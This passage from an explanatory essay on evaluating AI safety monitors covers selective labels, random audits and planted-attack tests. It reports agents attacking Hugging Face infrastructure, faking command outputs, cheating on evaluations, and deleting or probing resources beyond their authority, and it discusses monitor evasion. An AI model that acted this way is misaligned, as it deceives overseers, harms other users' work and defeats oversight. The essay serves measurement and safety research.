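| What was the model or user aiming at? | Written reasoning; behaviour when circumstances change | Probably to tidy up, as asked |
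| Would harm have followed? | The outcome, or a rerun in a copy of the system | Three branches held work that existed nowhere else, though the team later restored them |

An agent can delete something without permission but for a good reason, and do no damage. The correct verdict on that session depends on whether the monitor is meant to detect unauthorized actions, bad intent or damage. A company has to choose among these before it counts the monitor's mistakes.

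### What happened

The correct verdict should be easy to determine for computer code, because anyone can run it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems, relies on running the code. A model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and the fix counts as correct only if it passes every test. Three experts independently reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024.

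OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examines 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in the tests or the description.

In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected working code over details of how the programmer had written it. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also checked the fixes for two other bugs, so a model that fixed only the described bug would fail. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

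The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI checked problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have broken tests. Even if all the rest are sound, the 82 faulty problems are 16% of the 500.

A pass can mislead too, because the model may have remembered the solution from training instead of working it out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, it recalled a setting that the tests required but the description did not. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, so all of them had been trained on part of the set.

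OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI later audited that set and found that about 30% of its 731 public problems were broken.

Most sessions have no tests, so reviewers depend on the log, which agents can falsify. The main outside account of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had faked the recorded result of a command. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The fakes METR found were small, obvious trials. More skilful ones would be harder to spot, and METR could not rule out that it had missed some.

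### Whether the action was authorised

Two careful people would agree on which branches the agent deleted, but they might well disagree on whether "clean up old branches" covered the deletions. One could argue that most of a team's old branches are on the shared server, so deleting only those on the programmer's own computer would have been pointless. The other could argue that nobody should delete shared work on a vague instruction. Both know the relevant facts, but they have different rules for how much an instruction permits.

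A written rule would help them agree. Under Anthropic's rule for auto mode, whatever the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so both would label the deletion unauthorised. But that label is reliable only under that rule. Under a looser rule, a monitor that blocked the same command would have raised a false alarm.

Asking the user what they meant also helps, but their answer is more trustworthy if they give it before they know the result. A programmer who has just lost three branches of unique work has a strong motive to say they meant only the local branches.

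A user's wishes aren't always enough to authorise an action. In a case Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. If that job belonged to a colleague, the user may have had no right to authorise its deletion, even if they wanted it.

Instructions can also conflict, as when OpenAI's rule to post only on Slack contradicted the benchmark's instructions to post on GitHub. The benchmark's instructions partly excuse the long-running model's goal of posting there, but they don't excuse bypassing the restrictions on outside access.

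Consent also explains most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined. In these cases, the classifier identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had permitted the action. For example, if a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to shared code), the classifier might treat this as permission to force-push over the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. This is unsurprising, because a classifier that interprets consent more strictly will also block actions that users wanted.

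The labels in Anthropic's tests came from different sources. The 52 real overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or in which someone or something had flagged it afterwards. The 1,000 attempts at data theft were synthetic, so Anthropic knew their correct labels from the start. This difference may partly explain why auto mode missed a larger share of the real actions than of the synthetic ones. Sending a password to a stranger is wrong under almost any rule, while many of the real cases depended on consent.

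Even auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, or about 40 blocks in 10,000 real tool calls, depends on how the calls were labeled. If Anthropic counted every block as a mistake, the rate is slightly too high. For example, if 10 of the calls were overreach and auto mode blocked 8 of them, the true rate would be 32 in 9,990, or about 0.3%.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

Nobody can observe an aim directly, even with excellent records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from an unauthorised message board that about 1,200 agents had used. Roughly 700 of those agents joined the attack.

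The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Its developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into in the required way, which means many agents had an impossible task. METR concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, more than by a wish to steal answers.

To reach that view, METR had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other runs, and 21 in helping other agents. When it had to pick one main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30. METR did not have time to check these labels carefully. It also thought the two leading motives were often hard to separate, and records of other runs might have shown how the scorer worked.

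The agents' beliefs support METR's reading better than the labels do. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers to their tasks, so they had little need to steal any. But they had read the paper about the test and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone. An investigator who knew the real scoring system but not the agents' mistaken belief would have found the attack senseless.

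One reason for caution is that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that read most of the material, had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had given a malicious change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-sounding description. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious. Another reason for caution is that the investigators couldn't run experiments on the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

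The share of agents counted also depended on the criteria. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier counts with looser criteria, which included other ways of tampering with the scorer, gave about 50%.

The investigators could be fairly confident that the agents knew the attack was unauthorised, but less confident about why they went ahead. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that METR searched for this, it saw no agent conclude that the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

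The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to also cover whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour. The August work's scope did not include these questions, and METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

### Why deception detectors lack test cases

A deception detector has to identify what the system was trying to do, because the same false sentence can be a lie, a mistake or a line in a story. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or deceptive. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve a goal.

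It is hard to tell whether behaviour is strategic or just a learnt habit. A dog that whines at the door may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or it may only have learnt that whining gets it into the garden. One way to find out is to see what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learnt to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its bias on purpose, or it may have picked up a habit of phrasing.

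Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that says something false in character may not be lying, just as an actor isn't lying to the audience. Researchers often get models to say false things by putting them in a scenario, such as one in which a secret-service agent has to answer the US president's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all was well, but it wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and tone of voice. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like these, it very often guessed an AI researcher.

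A prompt can even change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, its false claim to be Qwen was honest.

People normally infer someone's beliefs from their actions and known aims, or their aims from their actions and known beliefs. A dog that edges towards unattended food presumably wants to eat it, so its caution reveals what it believes about its owner. A language model's aims and beliefs are both uncertain, and in an ordinary chat its only actions are words.

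Smith and colleagues consider five replies to their argument, each a way to get by without perfect examples.

| Proposal | What it offers | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false | Easier to produce than strategic deception | Someone still has to know what the model believes |
| Label sessions by the model's written reasoning | Usually clear when the model writes down a plan to deceive | Deception that the model never writes down gets the label "honest" |
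| Train a chosen belief into a model | Developers know which belief they tried to implant | They still have to check that the model holds it |
| Study behaviour in real use | A model's actions can contradict its words | Each action has more possible explanations |
| Test on simple cases and hope the detector works on hard ones | Has succeeded elsewhere in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without labelled hard cases |

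Written reasoning is the most useful of these at present, and the paper accepts it as a sound source of labels for current models. The Hugging Face transcripts, which are more recent than the paper, combine written plans with real actions. Agents that faked results to mislead a scorer are probably better examples of strategic deception than a model playing a secret-service agent. But a detector tested only on these transcripts might have learnt to recognise talk of deception, and it could then fail on a model that did not write its plans down.

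Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently show that a detector works, and that a company would want that evidence before pausing a model because one went off. They do not claim that detectors are bound to fail.

### Whether harm would have followed

A successful block prevents the event that would have shown whether it was needed. If auto mode stops the deletion of a team's branches, nobody learns whether the team would have missed them. A banned user who never attacks anyone may have been harmless all along, or the ban may have stopped them.

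A company that labelled sessions by their outcome alone would count its monitor's successes as errors. Suppose a monitor blocks 83 of 100 destructive deletions. Only the 17 it missed do any damage, so only those 17 would be labelled harmful. The monitor's recall would be 0% instead of 83%, and all 83 correct blocks would count as false alarms.

Inspection can still settle some cases. The team can check whether the branches that the agent tried to delete hold unique work. OpenAI describes a model that found its commands hanging and tried to kill every process it could on that part of the cluster. The command timed out before it ran, and OpenAI judged the incident low in severity. The command's immediate effect is easy to predict because it does the same thing every time, but the damage would have depended on what else was running there.

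Developers can also rerun the agent in a copy of the system with the block switched off. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents to test its new safeguards, it warned that the model might not repeat the same action, because its behaviour is partly random and the copy was imperfect. Many reruns would help developers estimate how likely the action is. If the agent deletes the branches in 30 of 100 reruns, it has roughly a 30% chance of doing so in that copy, but this still doesn't show what it would have done in the original session.

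A company can't observe how the same person would have acted if it had treated them differently. It could compare similar users whom it treated differently, but it would be wrong to leave a credible attacker alone just to make that comparison.

An accidental interruption hides the outcome in the same way. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment on July 12, probably because something external ended their runs. METR could not tell whether they would otherwise have achieved their goals.

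### One model, three time horizons

The choice of verdict can greatly change a measurement even when evaluators know what happened. METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026).

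METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that spelled out the expected answer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts such runs as failures. For Sol, METR also published results with these runs treated in two other ways.

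| Runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The last estimate is about 24 times the first, though both come from the same runs. An invented example shows how this can happen. A model attempts ten very long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator discards those runs (two of the remaining five) and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the last figure is above 50%, so only counting cheating as success would put the time horizon beyond the length of those tasks.

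Counting cheating as failure measures what a model achieves within the rules, but it treats the model as unable to solve those tasks honestly, which the runs don't show. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can get a scorer to accept, and copying the answer to a 200-hour task may take very little skill.

Models probably cheat more on tasks they can't solve, so discarding the runs with detected cheating makes the model look better than it is. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Under all three treatments, any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success.

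METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

### Can anyone test a monitor without ground truth?

With so many doubtful labels, a sceptic could conclude that nobody can evaluate these monitors at all. That argument has three premises:

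1. Evaluating a monitor means comparing its flags with the correct verdicts.
2. Nobody has the correct verdicts.
3. Imperfect verdicts are no substitute.

The first premise is true of recall and the false-positive rate, but some useful tests need no verdicts. Suppose a monitor blocks one delete command and allows another that differs only in the name of a scratch folder. If the name can't matter, one of those decisions is wrong, even if nobody knows which. Tests like this can show that a monitor is bad but not that it is good, since a monitor that never flags anything would pass them all.

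The second premise is too broad. Anthropic knew that the 1,053 commands it planted in its study of human approval were dangerous, because it had chosen them. Planted cases may be easier than real ones, but their labels are reliable. In many real sessions, too, reviewers can use a good log to establish what happened and a written rule to settle most questions of authorisation.

A monitor that guards a database doesn't need to identify an aim. Anthropic wants auto mode to block a dangerous action whether the agent was overeager, mistaken, hijacked or misaligned. Identifying an aim matters much more for a detector of strategic deception, or for a system that predicts whether a user will attack someone.

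The third premise is partly right. The invented monitor introduced at the start flagged 16 of 20 harmful sessions and 49 of 980 harmless ones. Suppose a reviewer labels all 1,000 sessions and mislabels a random 5% of each kind. The reviewer then labels 68 sessions as harmful, but only 19 of them are. The monitor flagged about 18 of those 68, so its recall appears to be 26% when it is really 80%.

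The reviewer's mistakes distort precision much less than recall. The reviewer would label about 18 of the 65 flagged sessions harmful, or 27%, when the true figure is 25%. Most of the mistakes are on the many harmless sessions that the monitor didn't flag, and mistakes there affect recall but not precision.

A company that knows how often its reviewer is wrong can correct for those mistakes if they are unrelated to the monitor's. But the two may be related. In Anthropic's study, people were worse at spotting the commands that auto mode had missed. If the reviewer and the monitor overlook the same harmful sessions, the monitor's recall will look higher than it is.

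The sceptic's doubts are therefore mostly wrong for monitors of actions but, for now, mostly justified for monitors of motives, where even an improvement is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learnt to evade detection.

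## Measuring errors when most sessions are never reviewed

Suppose a monitor scores a million sessions in a month and flags 1,000. Staff read all 1,000 and confirm that 200 are harmful, so the monitor's precision is 20%. Its recall could still be almost anything, because nobody has read the other 999,000 sessions. Recall is 100% if those sessions are all harmless, but only 10% if 1,800 of them are harmful.

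Statisticians call this gap selective labels, because only the cases the system picked out get a verdict. More careful reviewers can't close the gap, since they never see the sessions the monitor missed. Appeals don't help either, because people appeal only when their sessions are flagged.

### From biopsies to bail

Doctors call this problem verification bias. Men usually have a biopsy for prostate cancer only if their blood test result is above some limit, so little is known about how many men below the limit have cancer. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example of a cancer scan for 500 people.

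| | Abnormal scan | Normal scan |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 400 |
| Patients who had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
| Cancers found | 50 | 5 |
| Estimated cancers among all patients | 67 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with only a tenth of those with normal scans. If we scale up both groups to account for the patients who didn't have a biopsy, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

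The correction depends heavily on the few cancers found after a normal scan. If the doctors had found two instead of five, the corrected recall would be 77%. It would be 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also describe a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% recall after such a correction. They calculate that a single missed case would have reduced it to 70%.

Precision is easier to measure. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that estimates of it stay unbiased if the test result alone determines who gets checked, but not if doctors also consider other information. A company that reads all its flags, or a random sample of them, can therefore measure precision without this bias. At Anthropic, software picks about 50 flagged transcripts a week for staff. If it chooses the most worrying ones, the share of those 50 that are harmful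 will overstate the first monitor's precision.

The term "selective labels" comes from work on bail by Lakkaraju and colleagues, *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so nobody can check whether an algorithm would have been right to release someone the judge jailed. Their method, contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the people lenient judges released, whose outcomes are known, and tests which of them the algorithm would have jailed.

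A company could do something similar with thresholds. If its staff once reviewed every session that scored above 0.3, it can work out how a threshold of 0.8 would have performed on those sessions, but it learns nothing about sessions that scored below 0.3.

Statistical corrections need assumptions about how cases came to be checked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers decision makers who see things that the data don't record, as a judge might in court. In that situation, the paper obtains partial answers for only certain measures of error. To get a single estimate, it assumes that whether a case was checked depended only on recorded information, and that every kind of case had some chance of being checked.

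*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that it is rarely reasonable to assume every case had a chance of being labelled, because some cases look so clear to experts that they never get a label. If staff read only flagged sessions, a session that scores 0.01 never gets one either. Choosing sessions at random meets both assumptions, since every session then has a known chance of review and nobody's judgement affects the choice.

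The problem also affects tests of new monitors. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that system is meant to improve. If a company tests a new monitor on the old monitor's confirmed flags, the new one could get a perfect score while missing everything the old one missed.

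### What a random audit can show

Suppose the company with 1,000 flags also reads 3,000 random unflagged sessions and finds nothing harmful. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons of a rule for such results. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ n when n is above 30.

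The rule follows from the chance of finding nothing. If a share r of the unflagged sessions is harmful, the chance that n random ones are all harmless is

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

which falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

For 3,000 clean reviews, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1%. That would be 999 of the 999,000 unflagged sessions. The monitor caught 200 harmful sessions, so its recall could be as low as 200 ÷ (200 + 999), or about 17%.

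To show that recall is at least 80%, the company has to rule out more than 50 misses, since 200 is 80% of 250. Fifty misses in 999,000 sessions is a rate of about 0.005%, and 3 ÷ 0.00005 is 60,000.

| Random unflagged sessions read, all harmless | Highest plausible share harmful | Highest plausible number missed | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 999 | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 300 | 40% |
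| 60,000 | 0.005% | about 50 | 80% |
| 135,000 | 0.002% | about 22 | 90% |

At ten minutes a session, 60,000 reviews take 10,000 hours, which is five or six people's work for a year.

A small audit that finds a harmful session is hardly more informative than one that finds none. One harmful session among the 3,000 would give an estimate of about 333 misses and a recall of 38%, but the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from roughly 10% to 96%.

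The company can make an audit more efficient by looking where misses are most likely. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the published error rates for auto mode imply that, out of every million actions, the reasoning stage clears about 81,000 that the fast filter flagged, including about 10 harmful ones. The filter leaves about 915,000 actions unflagged, including about 7 harmful ones. An hour spent reviewing cleared flags would therefore find about 18 times as many misses as an hour spent reviewing unflagged actions. The company would still need to sample the unflagged actions separately, because the cleared flags don't show how many harmful actions the filter missed.

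All these calculations assume that reviewers make no errors. If reviewers overlook the same share of harmful sessions among the flags and in the random sample, the errors roughly cancel out in the recall estimate. But they probably overlook a larger share in the random sample, because people miss more when harm is rare. About 20% of the flagged sessions are harmful, but hardly any of the random ones are. If reviewers find every harmful flagged session but only half of the harmful random ones, 60,000 clean reviews show a recall of at least 67%, not 80%. Reviewers can also wrongly call harmless sessions harmful. If they did this once in every 1,000 random sessions, they would count about 60 harmless sessions as misses in 60,000 reviews.

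Random audits also intrude on users who have given no cause for suspicion. OpenAI's policy is to review material for child sexual exploitation only after a classifier has flagged it, which rules out random audits. A model could read the random sample instead of a person, though it might miss the same sessions the monitor does.

### Working backwards from the flag rate

Without a large audit, a company might try to estimate how much harm there is from the number of flags. Every flag is either correct or false, so

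flag rate = recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

Solving for the base rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978:

base rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

Specificity is one minus the false-positive rate.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. An earlier study had estimated the test's recall at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. Correcting with these figures lowers the estimated share of participants with HIV to 2.4%. The specificity was measured on only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself.

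The formula is even more fragile for monitors, because harmful actions are much rarer. Suppose a monitor with 83% recall flags 0.45% of actions. If its false-positive rate is 0.40%, the estimated base rate is

(0.0045 + 0.9960 − 1) ÷ (0.83 + 0.9960 − 1) ≈ 0.06%

or about 600 harmful actions per million. If the false-positive rate is 0.45%, the estimate is zero. At 0.50% it is minus 0.06%, which is impossible and would mean that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

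Anthropic's published false-positive rate of 0.4% has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%, which is too wide to distinguish these three cases. Narrowing the interval to 0.01 percentage points either side would take about 1.5 million actions known to be harmless. Errors in recall matter less, because halving recall would only double the estimate, to 0.12%.

Edwards and colleagues also stress that the error rates must hold for the group under study. Anthropic measured its 0.4% rate on its own employees' work. If auto mode wrongly blocks more commands at a company with unusual servers, the formula would count those extra blocks as evidence of harmful actions. The formula also takes recall as an input, so a company can't use it to find its monitor's recall.

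### Substitutes for random review

Developers and researchers have tried several easier ways to find out what monitors miss. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, for example, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous tasks, called AmPermBench, and used it to test auto mode.

| Method | Design | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted attacks | Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions | Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after changes | It covers only attacks that somebody thought of |
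| Ambiguous tasks | Ji and colleagues gave an agent 128 requests and judged 253 actions | Auto mode missed 81.0% of unsafe actions, and 70.3% of those its classifier saw | The tasks were designed to be hard |
| Replay | OpenAI recreated situations in which its model had misbehaved | New safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions | It covers only failures that OpenAI already knew about |
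| Re-grading | Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions again | Serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions | It leaves out sessions that nobody flagged |

### Planted attacks

Planting attacks avoids selective labels because the tester knows which actions are harmful, including those the monitor misses. Apollo Research spent two weeks testing auto mode this way, with attacks covering broad failures, data theft and safety-related threats. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

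Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. This is better evidence of improvement than the fall from 12% to 7%, which also includes attacks Anthropic had seen. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

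Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test from another company, Trajectory Labs. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule for zero events, 720 failed attempts would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But repeated runs of the same scenario are not independent. If all ten always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent attempts, and the limit would be about 4%.

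The zero is also weak evidence that auto mode itself adds protection, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. With permission checks switched off, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. If that figure covers the same three models, it amounts to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts.

### Ambiguous requests

AmPermBench resembles the branch case more closely. Its requests are for ordinary work, such as deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. They vary in how vague they are, how many things they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. Ji and colleagues tested an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all of them in isolated environments.

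| | Unsafe actions | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the classifier | 91 | 64 | 70.3% |
| Outside its coverage | 51 | 51 | 100% |
| Total | 142 | 115 | 81.0% |

In this test, the actions that auto mode lets through without running the classifier on them often weren't routine, and every unsafe one counted as a miss.

Claude Opus labelled each action by judging whether it stayed within what a written rule allowed. Under that rule, for example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" authorises the agent to cancel only that user's jobs for that ticket. A person checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would lower the overall miss rate only from 81.0% to 79.6%.

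This check shows that the judge mostly applied the rule correctly, but people could still disagree with the rule. AmPermBench treats the remark that a job "could use attention" as permission to cancel it. Anthropic's classifier is stricter and treats "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. Some blocks that AmPermBench counts as false alarms may therefore be correct under Anthropic's rule. The classifier blocked 22 of the 69 safe actions it checked (31.9%), but the agent sometimes retried blocked commands one at a time, which added to the count.

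The overall miss rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Tasks that involved clearing out stored files account for 78 of the 115 misses, and without them the miss rate would be 64%. In the branch deletion tasks, the classifier saw every action and allowed 17 of the 22 unsafe ones. Anthropic wrote that auto mode would block the deletion in the branch case, but this result suggests that it often allows similar deletions. The sample is small, though, with one run per request, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since Ji and colleagues published their results in April.

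### Replays and re-grading

OpenAI replayed what it calls a small set of past failures, without publishing how many there were or what share its new safeguards caught.

Because the model's behaviour is partly random, it may not repeat the same action when an incident is replayed. Suppose OpenAI replays 20 incidents, the model misbehaves again in 12, and the monitor catches 9 of those. The monitor's recall is 9 out of 12, or 75%. The other 8 runs are excluded because they contained nothing to catch. Counting them as misses would understate recall, and counting them as successes would overstate it.

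Developers could also run the new monitor on the saved transcripts, which are certain to contain the misbehaviour. But they wouldn't learn how the agent reacts to being stopped, which matters for a model that has already worked around one scanner.

In one of the missed actions that OpenAI rated low severity, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. An outside reviewer might have rated this as more severe. The replay also has the same selective labels problem as OpenAI's earlier monitoring, because it can't include failures that nobody noticed.

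Anthropic's re-grading study compares sessions run under auto mode with sessions in which people approved actions by hand. Anthropic found that the two groups differed in the same direction at every severity level it tested. But the study's percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety pipeline flagged in each group.

In an invented example, 100,000 sessions run in manual mode and 100,000 in auto mode. In each mode, 63 sessions contain serious unrequested harm, and the pipeline flags all of them. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions contain such harm, even though auto mode was no safer. The pipeline might flag more harmless sessions in auto mode if, for instance, it tends to flag sessions with blocked commands.

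Users also chose their own setting at the time, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, which probably leaves out many companies with confidential code. If auto mode sessions were longer, each had more chances for something to go wrong, which would make auto mode's lower figure more impressive. The study is modest evidence that auto mode does less harm than manual approval, and it gives no miss rate for either.

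### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

In Anthropic's tests, auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions, about a fifth of the miss rate in AmPermBench. Ji and colleagues don't see this as a contradiction, because the two tests used very different cases.

A miss rate is an average over the harmful actions in a test, so it depends on how many of them are hard to catch. Suppose a monitor misses 5% of easy cases and 85% of hard ones, where the hard ones include actions it never examines. The same monitor would miss 17% of all cases in a test where 15% are hard, and 81% in a test where 95% are hard.

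AmPermBench places permitted and forbidden targets close together, so that an agent has to choose between a user's own job and a colleague's job with a similar name. It is fairer to compare the 17% with the 70.3%, because both figures describe actions that the classifier judged, but the two tests still used different rules for what counts as authorised.

The 17% miss rate may also be biased, because Anthropic's sample of 52 contained only refused or flagged actions and so left out harmful ones that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for the classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is above 17%. The study with 1,053 testers gives some reason to suspect this, since people were less likely to refuse the dangerous commands that auto mode missed.

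A particular team can't predict its own miss rate from either figure. Requests like those in AmPermBench may be rare for a team that mostly edits its own code, but a team that manages shared servers may give them to an agent every day and should probably plan for a miss rate well above 17%.

### What to publish with an error rate

A reader can interpret a published error rate only if it comes with certain details:

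- what counted as harmful, who or what decided, and how often a second judge agreed
- whether the rate is per action, session or account, and which kinds of action the monitor doesn't examine
- how the cases were chosen and whose work they came from
- the number of cases and a confidence interval
- the version of the monitor and its other error rate at the same setting
- for precision, the base rate in the test and in real use

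Anthropic reported several of these with its 17% figure. A fuller statement would be that auto mode's classifier, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, allowed 9 of 52 overeager actions that Anthropic employees had refused or that were flagged afterwards (17%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%), and that at the same setting it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by employees. This wording would keep most readers from taking 17% as the share of all harmful actions that auto mode misses.
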